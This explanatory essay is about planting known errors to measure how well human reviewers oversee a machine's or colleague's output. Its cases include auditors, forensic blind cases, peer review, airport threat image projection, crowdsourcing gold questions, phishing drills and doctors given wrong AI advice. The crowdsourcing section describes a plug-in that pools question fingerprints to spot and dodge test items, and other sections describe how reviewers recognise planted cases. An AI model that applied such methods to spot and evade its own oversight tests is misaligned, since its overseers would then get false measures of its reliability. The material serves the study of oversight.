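| Catch rate (h) | False rejection rate (f) | Machine's error share (p) | Errors approved per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | **0.1%** | **1.5%** | **60** |
| 80% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 23 |
| 40% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 135 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 4.5% | 362 |
| 60% | 0% | 1.7% | 67 |
| 60% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 34 |
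| 60% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 7 |

If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, more than twice as many errors get through as the organisation estimates. Sampling error alone can make the estimate nearly as wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 of 50 planted errors may have a true catch rate from 46% to 72%, so the number of approved errors could be between 34 and 105.

The false rejection rate matters most when it is close to the override rate, because nearly all the rejections are then mistakes and the machine may be almost perfect. Measuring it precisely takes many planted items. If reviewers reject one of 1,000 known-good items, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.56%, and the estimate of approved errors falls from 65 to 30 across that range.

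Rechecking the rejections takes less work. If a second person checks all 100 rejections and finds that 90 were justified, the reviewers caught 90 real errors. At a catch rate of 60%, there were 90/0.6 = 150 errors, and 60 got through. This is Mills's formula, with the machine's errors in place of the program's real faults, and it can be used without knowing f. It still depends on planted errors being as hard to catch as real ones.

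Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show how much the estimated share of bad commands can vary when f, the rate at which users wrongly reject good commands, is unknown. Users rejected about 3% of permission prompts in August 2026, and the paid testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. Assuming users catch bad commands at the testers' rate, 22% of the commands they see are bad if they never reject a good one, 4.5% if they wrongly reject 2.5% of good ones, and none if they wrongly reject 3%.

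### How many planted errors auditors find

Auditors record their tests of a client's accounts and their conclusions in a file of working papers, which a more senior colleague then reviews. The reviewer has to find a few mistakes in someone else's mostly sound work, much like a person checking a machine's output.

Researchers have tested audit reviewers by planting errors in the files of invented clients. Ramsay's 1994 experiment, which later studies built on, separated mechanical errors from conceptual ones. A mechanical error is a wrong calculation or a number copied incorrectly from elsewhere in the file. A conceptual error is a misused audit test or a misread result that leads the auditor to stop when more work is necessary. Ramsay found that managers were better at detecting conceptual errors, while the seniors below them were better at detecting mechanical ones.

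*Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance* (Harding and Trotman, 1999) found the same pattern one rank lower. Staff auditors, the most junior rank, spotted more mechanical errors than seniors did, and seniors spotted more conceptual ones. When the researchers combined individual reviewers' results into pairs, a staff auditor and a senior did better than two people of the same rank.

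Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*, report a test of whether audit firms should have each rank look only for the errors it is good at finding. The participants were 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm. Reviewers who looked for one type of error took longer on average and made more mistakes than those who looked for everything.

These differences between ranks also affect the two-team estimate. Suppose a file contains 20 mechanical and 20 conceptual errors. The senior finds 60% of the mechanical errors and 20% of the conceptual ones, while the manager finds 20% of the mechanical errors and 60% of the conceptual ones. Each finds 16 errors, but they have only about 5 in common, so the method estimates 53 errors instead of 40. The estimate is too high when reviewers have different strengths, as here, and too low when they tend to miss the same errors.

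Knowledge of the client's industry also matters. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, tested audit seniors and managers inside and outside the industries in which they specialised. Each rank found errors that the other missed when working within its specialism, but neither was effective outside it. Real teams found fewer mechanical errors than the combined results of two auditors working alone, but did equally well on conceptual errors.

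Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, report that reviewers in these experiments rarely find more than half of the planted errors, even in highly simplified settings, and find less than half in more realistic ones. The highest catch rate they cite is 75%, from Owhoso and colleagues, for industry specialists looking for errors common in their own industry. A firm that planted only such errors might measure a catch rate of 75% while its reviewers caught half of the real errors. As in the software example, it would then think that 10 errors remained when there were 30.

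Novices do much worse. Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development*, had accounting master's students review a fictional canoe company's investment file that contained eight errors. In one, the debit and credit of a correction were reversed. In another, a junior auditor had signed off a check of an investment's year-end value after testing only its purchase price. The 67 students whose answers Carrasco analysed found one error on average. They had only about seven weeks of audit experience, so the result is weak evidence about practising reviewers.

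Some of the students worked in a room with a person playing an audit manager. They knew this person would not look at their work, but they found 1.3 errors on average, compared with 0.8 for students who worked alone. Audit firms increasingly send basic work to service centres, so junior auditors may review work they have never done themselves. For this reason, Carrasco also had half of the students prepare a similar file beforehand. Preparing a file helped students find mechanical errors, but only with the manager in the room. The four groups had 14 to 19 students each, so the pattern may not replicate, but it suggests that a catch rate depends on working conditions as well as skill.

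A firm cannot replace planted-error tests by asking reviewers how well they did. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that staff and senior auditors were both overconfident in their judgements of errors in working papers. Published studies of accounting errors are also of little help in choosing what to plant, because most use errors that auditors had already detected and recorded, according to *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*.

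Auditors may also notice an error and not report it. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors at German firms what they would do if they found a serious error after the official review had ended. The auditors were more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's, and more willing to report when their office treated errors as lessons rather than grounds for blame. Both effects appeared only for mechanical errors. In an office that blames people for errors, a catch rate may therefore reflect reviewers' willingness to report errors as well as their ability to notice them.

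### Blind samples in a crime laboratory

Forensic laboratories test analysts every year with samples from outside suppliers, but the analysts usually know which samples are tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study that sent laboratories both declared and disguised test samples. The laboratories made more errors on the disguised samples, both false positives and false negatives.

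In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began planting invented cases in its own casework. Its quality division, which is separate from the analysts, prepares the cases. For a drink-driving case, staff buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the supplier's label and put the tubes in a standard police kit. They add a name from a website that generates fake ones and a real case number from the police records system. Several officers have let the division submit requests in their names, and it tells them each time so they can play along if an analyst calls.

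The division also has to keep its fake cases out of real investigations. Staff volunteers supply the fingerprints, which are stored under false names in a local database. The fake cases always involve property or other nonviolent crimes, because the laboratory searches prints from such cases only locally. A wider search would find the volunteers' real names, since the state and federal databases hold the fingerprints of all staff.

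By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these cases, and the laboratory judged every result satisfactory. A perfect score does not rule out a nonzero error rate, especially in sections that completed few cases. The last column gives the highest true error rate consistent with a perfect score, calculated with Wilson's formula.

| Section | Cases completed | Cases recognised as tests | Highest error rate that fits |
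|---|---|---|---|
| Blood and urine | 381 | 13 | 1.0% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 1.3% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 3.5% |
| Developing fingerprints | 34 | 3 | 10% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 13% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 19% |

(The remaining 54 cases were digital and audio evidence, and firearms cases in which examiners knew that they were taking part in a check.)

In 2018 the target for planted cases was 5% of each section's workload, which meant 14 a month for the blood and urine section. That section must therefore have handled about 280 cases a month, or 3,400 a year. The perfect score on 381 samples does not rule out an error rate of 1.0%, which would mean about 34 wrong results a year.

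A satisfactory result did not always mean that everything had gone right. In one drug case, the police form had a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination of the packaging. The supervisor and the analyst both missed it, and the analysis went ahead, which made the fingerprint request useless. The laboratory then added a third check. In a case with a mobile phone, the analyst captured only some of the text messages, so the laboratory rewrote its instructions. Both flaws came to light because the planted cases went through the whole process, and a test of the chemistry or the phone software alone would have missed them.

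The answer key can also be wrong. An analyst once reported methamphetamine and cocaine in a sample that was meant to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. If the laboratory had trusted its key, it would have recorded a correct result as an error. Whoever runs such a test should investigate each apparent error before blaming the person tested.

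Analysts recognised 51 of the 901 planted cases, or 6%. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so staff began to write messily or with the wrong hand. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Another thought a gun smelled familiar and correctly called the case a test, although she had never handled that gun. One crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold it. To learn how to improve its disguises, the laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a planted case and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess, though Hundl and colleagues say the reward also made analysts hyperaware of the programme.

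The only expensive supplies were for blood samples, which cost almost $29,000 in 2018. The main cost is labour, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff.

### What counts as a catch

Houston's later results for firearms show how much a score depends on the marking. Examiners compare bullets or cartridge cases under a microscope to decide whether the same gun fired them. They can answer yes, no or "inconclusive". Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, analyse 51 planted cases that the laboratory completed by June 2021:

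| True answer | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) | 0 |

The examiners never gave a definite answer that was wrong. But when the bullets or cartridge cases came from different guns, they failed to say so about three times in four, which could matter a great deal to a suspect whose gun was not used in the crime.

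Neuman and colleagues argue that "inconclusive" is not an error, because some items don't carry enough information to support a conclusion. The laboratory had made some cases difficult on purpose, for instance by using Glock pistols, which leave poor marks on bullets. Their defence is reasonable, but the laboratory did not consistently record in advance which comparisons it expected to be inconclusive, so nobody can now tell how many of the 225 inconclusive answers were correct. The same problem arises when a reviewer passes a planted error to a colleague or asks for more information, so the organisation has to decide beforehand whether that counts as a catch.

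Peer reviewers at medical journals, the outside experts who check papers for flaws before publication, also miss planted errors. In an early experiment at the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*), summarised by HowStuffWorks, the editor Fiona Godlee and two colleagues put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

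Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, report a larger trial with 607 of the journal's reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors, and two of the three groups had some training after the first paper. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. On average they found 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. The training made little difference.

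Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary health care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers in the journal's eight-error experiment and later objected to this way of scoring. Greenhalgh had listed three fatal flaws, written that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered a fuller review if the editors wanted one, but they never asked for it. Counting errors made the review look poor, although it gave the editors everything they needed to reject the paper.

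The later trial partly supports Greenhalgh. Between 84% and 92% of trained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, as did 76% of untrained reviewers. That is a much better result than 30% if the test is whether reviewers would stop a bad paper. Their recommendations do not show that they read carefully, though. Reviewers who recommended rejection were more likely to name the most commonly caught error, a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, but more than a third of them missed it.

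The two figures are compatible because each paper had many errors. A reviewer with a 30% chance of spotting each error, independently of the others, has a 96% chance of finding at least one of nine. If the paper had only one error, the same reviewer would miss it 70% of the time. Bad decisions by a good machine are more likely to contain one error than nine, so a test of the people who review them should usually plant one error in each case.

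## How reviewers adapt to being tested

Airport screeners see planted images every working day for years, so they learn how the test works as well as learning about bombs. A medical journal's reviewers don't get that chance if the journal plants errors in a paper only once.

Suppose reviewers recognise a share a of the planted items as fakes and always reject those, while they catch the rest at their real rate, h. Their score is then

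score = a + (1 − a)·h

If reviewers' real catch rate is 70% and they recognise 6% of the planted items, as analysts did at the Houston forensic laboratory, they score 72% on the test. If they recognise half, they score 85%. Houston can correct for this because it rewards analysts for saying when they have spotted a planted case. The threat image projection (TIP) records that Buser and colleagues analysed contain only hits and misses, so the airport doesn't know what share of the planted items screeners recognised and can't make the correction.

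The formula assumes that reviewers treat all other cases as they always did. If they stop checking cases that don't look like tests, their real catch rate can fall to almost nothing while their score stays high.

### Recognising the fakes

Bassetti (2018), in *Airport security contradictions*, describes how screeners at an Italian international airport responded to planted images. Bassetti observed them at work, interviewed them and filmed them between April 2013 and March 2015. The screeners recognised some planted images because they looked artificial. They also treated every planted image as a chance for colleagues to learn and retold stories about earlier ones, so a trick that one person noticed could spread.

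Managers sent a formal letter of complaint to screeners with poor TIP results. The screeners showed these letters to one another. They did not accept the way the airport calculated the scores, so they were not ashamed of a bad one. Screeners could also get such a letter if a passenger found them unkind, or if they let a prohibited but harmless object through to keep the queue moving. Screeners who slowed down to protect their TIP score therefore risked getting into trouble for something else.

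During the fieldwork the airport also changed its use of TIP. Public and private organisations shared responsibility for security there, which according to Bassetti had unplanned side effects that could increase the screeners' resistance. We can't tell from one airport how common any of this is, and Bassetti did not set out to measure catch rates. But these screeners dealt as a group with scores that were meant to correct them individually.

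*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* raises the worry that screeners may look for signs of projection, which real guns lack, instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that badly angled threats raised scores by only about one point, but their participants were new screeners who had not spent years comparing notes with colleagues, so the effect could be larger among experienced staff. Placing the threats carefully should help however large the effect is, though no study seems to have compared screeners' behaviour before and after an airport improved its images.

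### Learning the library

Familiarity with the pictures may explain part of the four-year rise in scores at the European airport, though Buser and colleagues could not separate it from experience, training or better recruitment.

A single screener had little chance to memorise the pictures. The average screener saw about 1,650 planted images over the four years, half from each of two libraries of 1,000 pictures. Each screener therefore saw a given picture less than once on average, and a given object about three times. A screener who worked there all four years might have seen each object five or six times.

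Fifty screeners together see about 2,900 planted images a month, nearly one and a half times the number of pictures in both libraries. If they discuss what they see, as the Italian screeners did, each of them can soon hear about most of the objects.

Screeners may raise their scores just by learning the test objects. When psychologists had people practise finding objects in X-ray images of cluttered bags, eye tracking showed that they became better at recognising the objects but no better at searching the bags. Their performance fell when unfamiliar objects appeared. A screener who knows the 150 or so bombs in a library may therefore be worse at spotting one built differently.

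The usual countermeasure is to replace some of the pictures in the library. If the European airport replaced pictures at random at its minimum rate of 10% a year, about two-thirds of the originals would still be in use after four years. No trial seems to have tested how fast an airport has to replace pictures to stop screeners from learning them.

An airport could use its existing records to check how much of experienced screeners' lead over recent recruits comes from familiarity with the test pictures. It would compare the two groups on both old and new pictures. If the experienced screeners are 10 points better on the old pictures but only 3 points better on the new ones, most of their lead comes from familiarity. If they are 10 points better on both, they have learned to find threats.

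### Crowd workers who pool what they see

The clearest evidence of how far people can get by pooling what they know comes from crowd work, in which companies pay people online for short tasks such as labelling sentences or pictures. To check the workers, a company plants "gold questions", to which it already knows the answers, among the tasks. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, studied a platform where by default a worker must get at least 70% of the gold questions right.

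Good gold questions are expensive to write, so companies reuse them, which makes them recognizable. Checco and colleagues describe a typical job with 2,000 ordinary questions, each answered by three workers, and 100 gold questions. Each worker starts with a quiz of ten gold questions and then gets pages of ten questions, one of which is gold. If workers complete three pages each, every ordinary question appears three times, while every gold question appears about 29 times. Workers who keep a joint count can identify the gold questions by frequency alone.

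The researchers designed a browser plug-in that does the counting. It turns each question into a short digital fingerprint, removes anything that could identify the worker, and sends the fingerprint to a shared server. The server groups nearly identical fingerprints, so it can also detect gold questions that a computer generated by varying a template. It then estimates how likely each question on the worker's page is to be gold.

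To test the method, they replayed the records of two real jobs in which workers had sorted sentences from political texts. In the simulation, workers spent time only on the questions that the plug-in marked. Their average accuracy on gold questions stayed above 70% in both jobs. In the first job, which had 336 workers, a worker could finish in as little as a fifth of the original time once the server had collected enough data, by answering two questions on each page properly and ignoring eight. In the second job, workers saved about half the time.

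This simulation describes a worst case, because every worker used the plug-in. If only a tenth of them had used it, they would have saved almost no time.

Real workers were more conscientious than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues asked 244 people from 46 countries to decide whether customer reviews of shoes and clothes mentioned a problem with size, a problem with fit, or neither. One question in five was gold. Some workers saw a coloured box marking every gold question. Compared with workers who had no boxes, they spent longer on the marked questions but about the same time on the whole task, and got 87% of the answers right rather than 79%. When the boxes missed a third of the gold questions, people worked much as they did without boxes.

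After the first three pages, workers with reliable boxes also did much better on the ordinary questions, getting 92% right against 64%. Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing where the tests were may have reduced stress. But in a pilot without boxes, workers got 90% of the ordinary questions right, so the group at 64% was probably unusually poor. The workers also knew that they were in an experiment and that the people running it had supplied the plug-in, so they had little reason to show that they would cheat. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave with a plug-in they had found themselves.

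Checco and colleagues consider several defences, but they tested only some of them:

| Defence | Tested? | Result or likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Write more gold questions | In the simulation | Workers needed longer to identify them but still passed; going from 4.4% to 12.4% gold adds about 54% to the cost of the job |
| Have more people answer each ordinary question | In the simulation | Limited effect, and it costs more |
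| Always use the least-seen gold question next | In the simulation | No significant difference |
| Keep the same workers for longer | In a mathematical model | Helps, because new workers use up gold questions in the opening quiz |
| Generate a new gold question every time | No | Should work if the questions differ enough, but needs careful design |
| Look for workers who rush ordinary questions | No | Catches honest fast workers, while cheats can hide by doing several tasks at once |

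Recent papers still describe this weakness. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions workers who flag repeated gold questions when the pool is small. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), on people who judge text for training language models, names collusion as a risk.

If an organisation shows the same planted error to several of its reviewers, they may recognise it as a test. An ordinary case usually reaches one reviewer, so a case that three colleagues remember is probably a test. The Boston mammography study avoided this by giving each planted case to only one radiologist. TIP projects a threat into a different bag each time, which hides some of the repetition, but the object stays the same.

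A fixed pattern also helps reviewers evade the test. If every page of ten questions contains exactly one gold question, a worker who has found it can safely neglect the other nine. If each question instead has a separate 10% chance of being gold, finding one gives the worker no information about the rest, and there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine is also gold. This uses no more gold questions on average, but Checco and colleagues did not test it. The FAA's plan for the CTX 5000 also used irregular spacing.

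### After the message "no planted item"

The feedback message that follows a TIP alarm can mislead screeners. According to Buser and colleagues, Schwaninger argued in 2009 that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once they learn that it holds no planted image.

A message that no image was planted should make a screener more suspicious of the bag. It is easy to conclude the opposite, because almost every gun a screener has ever found on the screen was planted. Suppose a million bags contain 29,000 planted threats and 5 real ones, and screeners flag 80% of both kinds of threat and 1% of harmless bags. Before the message, about one alarm in 8,200 concerns a real threat. After it, about one in 2,400 does, because the message rules out a planted image, which is the most common harmless explanation for an alarm.

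At the European airport, officers checked every such bag anyway, so a screener who had second thoughts could not clear it. This is a safeguard as long as the search is thorough. Letting screeners withdraw their own alarms after the message would be much riskier.

Buser and colleagues also recommend frequent covert tests, because they make screeners expect real threats. But the European airport ran only about one covert test with an item in a bag for every 1,000 planted images. At that rate, screeners still learn that a threat on the screen is almost always planted. Nobody seems to have measured how strong the false reassurance is, or how many covert tests would remove it.

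A covert test also has to come as a surprise. According to the TSA's *Covert Testing*, a web page archived in 2009, agents told the local police on the morning of a test, for safety, but local TSA managers learned about it only after it had started. Afterwards the agents explained the test to the screening officers and discussed the results with them. Telling managers late makes it hard for them to warn their staff, and the discussion afterwards lets officers learn from a miss.

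### Rewards, penalties and phishing exercises

Tying a score to retraining, rewards or penalties can change how people work. If the score counts only catches, the easiest way to raise it is to reject more bags, so an airport that penalizes low scores should count false rejections too.

Phishing exercises provide more evidence about incentives. A phishing email is made to look as if it came from someone trustworthy, so that the reader will click on a harmful link. Many employers plant fake ones among their staff's ordinary email, and an employee who clicks usually lands on a page that explains the mistake.

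Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. It randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked saw some form of training, while those in the control group saw an ordinary error page that did not mention phishing. Employees knew that such exercises took place but not when. The trial is a good test of feedback without punishment because the centre had assured employees that the results would not affect their jobs.

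Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of the control group. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them.

The researchers estimated that employees who completed an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to fail later tests. But these employees chose to finish it, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Among employees who got a static page of advice, those who completed it several times did worse later, probably in part because only people who clicked often could see it that many times.

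This seems to conflict with Wilkinson's inspection experiment, where feedback produced most of the improvement. The results may differ because Wilkinson's participants got feedback more often, with 40 signals planted in a single hour. At UC San Diego Health, employees could get feedback at most once a month, and only if they clicked on the link. In a typical exercise, about 90% of them did not click, so they got no feedback.

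The email's content affected click rates far more than training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. The vacation email fooled about 31% of employees whether or not they had been trained. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see its failure rate drop by 29 percentage points, regardless of what its staff had learned.

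Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, and 10% clicked three times or more. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for a given email, roughly two-thirds would have clicked at least once and about 6% three times or more. So employees differ in how likely they are to click, but not enough to single people out after one click. Subtracting the click rate from 100% also doesn't give the catch rate, because someone who ignores an email passes the test without noticing anything wrong with it.

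Ho and colleagues also summarise research on penalties and rewards. Lain and colleagues (2024) found that training after a failure did no better than an email that only warned of consequences for failing again. Both helped slightly, which suggests that employees mainly benefited from the reminder. Making the training compulsory or rewarding employees for it did not make it more effective. In an earlier, larger trial by Lain and colleagues, with about 14,000 employees over 15 months, those who got training after a click did worse than those who got none.

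Extra training for the worst performers has also had disappointing results. Gordon and colleagues followed hospital employees who had to take an intensive course after failing at least five exercises in about two years. In the next five exercises, they still failed more often than their colleagues. They might have done even worse without the course, since the study had no comparable group that didn't take it, but the result is a reason to doubt that compulsory retraining brings weak reviewers up to the standard of the others.

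Rewards may work better where people are paid by the task. According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, a 2011 study by Harris found that rewards for correct answers to gold questions made crowd workers more accurate. Shah and Zhou propose paying workers in a way that encourages them to skip questions they are unsure about. A reviewer with a similar option could pass a doubtful case to a colleague instead of guessing.

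In interviews, some employees said they welcomed the exercises as a chance to test themselves, but other studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that the exercises left staff more stressed and less confident, and that too many warnings caused fatigue.

### What radiologists would accept

Reviewers with enough influence can refuse to be tested. The academic radiologists surveyed in *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* were more often against monitoring with fictional patients than for it, with 16% strongly against and 4% strongly in favour.

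Besides the lost clinical time and the constant doubt about which patients are real, many of their objections concerned how the results would be used. Of those who replied, 67% named fear of disciplinary action as a barrier, 58% thought radiologists would feel upset or patronised, 52% mentioned fear of embarrassment, and 40% worried about a link to pay. Few people replied, and those who disliked the idea may have been more likely to answer, so these figures may overstate the opposition.

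The same radiologists were quite open to feedback. Nearly all (97%) thought the radiologist should see the result, and 55% wanted it immediately. After a miss, 76% wanted a simple acknowledgement on the spot, while 7% wanted a lesson followed by a test. More than half (57%) would let a radiology supervisor see the results, but only 6% would let a supervisor from outside radiology do so. A programme that tells radiologists about their misses and keeps the results within the department would therefore probably meet less resistance than one that reports them to hospital managers. The phishing trial suggests that a notice alone may not improve performance much, but the programme would still measure how many planted cases the department catches.

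Publishing only team scores is one way to reduce the fear, and a month of planted items is usually enough to judge a team but not a person. Individuals would have less reason to inflate their catch rate by rejecting everything doubtful, but also less reason to be careful, because one person's misses would hardly change the result. Colleagues would still gain by warning each other about planted cases, so an organisation that publishes team scores should give each planted item to only one member of the team. No study described here has compared team scores with individual ones.

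## What happens when the planted error is an AI's

A wrong AI answer can mislead a reviewer who would have got the case right alone. An airport screener who misses a planted gun hasn't been told that the bag is harmless, but someone reviewing an AI's work sees the AI's answer. Experiments with deliberately wrong AI outputs therefore need to measure both how many errors people catch and how much seeing the AI's answer changes their accuracy on those cases.

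### Wrong marks from an AI or a colleague

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, report the largest of these experiments, with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise from their own subject, with five answers, a checklist of which answers were right, and an earlier mark of 5 out of 10. The 5 was always wrong, because the student had either four right answers and deserved 8, or one right answer and deserved 2. The researchers told about half of the teachers, chosen at random, that the 5 came from a colleague, and the rest that it came from an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

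The researchers measured how far this new mark was from the deserved one, so a teacher who kept the 5 was 3 points out. When the student deserved 8, teachers were out by an average of 1.4 points if they believed a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 if they believed an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the student deserved 2, the label made no clear difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.4 points.

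Whether the wrong mark was labelled as a colleague's or an AI's mattered less than the mark itself. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the full 8, these averages would mean that 46% kept a colleague's mark and 53% kept an AI's. Teachers also gave marks in between, but they left much of an obvious mistake uncorrected under either label, even though the checklist showed that four of the five answers were right. It is unclear how much the 5 influenced them, because no group marked the same exercise without an earlier mark.

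Goulas and colleagues think that teachers accepted harsh marks from an AI because they saw it as competent and responsible. They base this on questions teachers answered after marking. By their analysis, perceived ability explains 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility 47%, so the two must overlap. But they also report that teachers rated the human colleague as more able than the AI whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation. The effect is better supported than the reasons for it. It was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology, but some of these differences may be due to chance.

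Every teacher saw one wrong mark and no right ones, so the experiment can't show how often teachers would have changed a correct AI mark. The same researchers have registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment of this kind, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of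 the next 40 were wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. When it was right, all three groups scored about 80%. The gap between those figures overstates the harm of wrong suggestions because it includes the benefit of right ones. The radiologists always had a suggestion, and some would have scored below 80% without one. Radiologists who rejected the AI's wrong rating but chose another wrong one were also scored as incorrect, so the share who rejected the wrong suggestion may be higher than the share who gave the right rating.

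*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids the first of these problems. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, reading each scan both with and without the AI's findings. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers correctly rated those scans as unremarkable.

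| Readers | Without the AI | With the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Without the AI, all three groups were about equally accurate on these scans. The AI's false alarm lowered the inexperienced readers' accuracy by 40 percentage points and did not change that of the very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the true differences could be much smaller or larger, but the design separates errors caused by the readers' own limits from errors caused by the AI, which Dratsch's figures combine. The inexperienced readers failed to call 37% of the scans unremarkable even when they worked alone, and the AI accounts for the rest of their errors.

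Radiologists can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists the predictions of a real system and found no improvement on average, because the radiologists gave those predictions too little weight. They could still trust wrong predictions too much, since someone who moves halfway towards every suggestion gives too little weight to the right ones and too much to the wrong ones. An experiment that counts only responses to wrong suggestions will miss the excess doubt about right ones.

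### Doctors with wrong language-model advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. The researchers gave half of the doctors the model's advice unchanged and put deliberate errors into the other half's advice on three of the six cases.

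Across all six cases, doctors with unchanged advice ranked the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for doctors given wrong advice on three of the cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the other three, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who did.

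The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to below the unaided level. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

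Errors of omission seem to be hard to catch in writing too. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained factual errors or left out something important. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies a group of about 20. Those doctors might have made some of the same omissions in replies they wrote themselves.

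### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Researchers can also ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's and let them revise it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answers of CORA, an AI system that looks up medical texts and cites them. The errors were CORA's own rather than planted, but the researchers knew the right answers, so they could score the doctors' responses as they would with planted errors.

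The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. From the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. Those 92 decisions divide as follows:

| Doctor's own answer | After seeing CORA's wrong answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Still wrong | 44 |
| Right | Changed to a wrong answer | 17 |
| Right | Kept the right answer | 31 |

The doctors ended up with the right answer in only 34% of these cases. But in 44 of the 61 failures they had been wrong before they saw CORA's answer, so the AI did not cause those errors. Training the doctors to be more sceptical of AI would have helped with at most the other 17. If the researchers had recorded only the final answers, all 61 would have looked like automation bias.

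Doctors in this study lost more by doubting good advice than by following bad advice, as Agarwal and colleagues would predict. In 171 decisions, the doctors started with a wrong answer while CORA had the right one, and in 61 of these their final answer was still wrong. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 17 cases.

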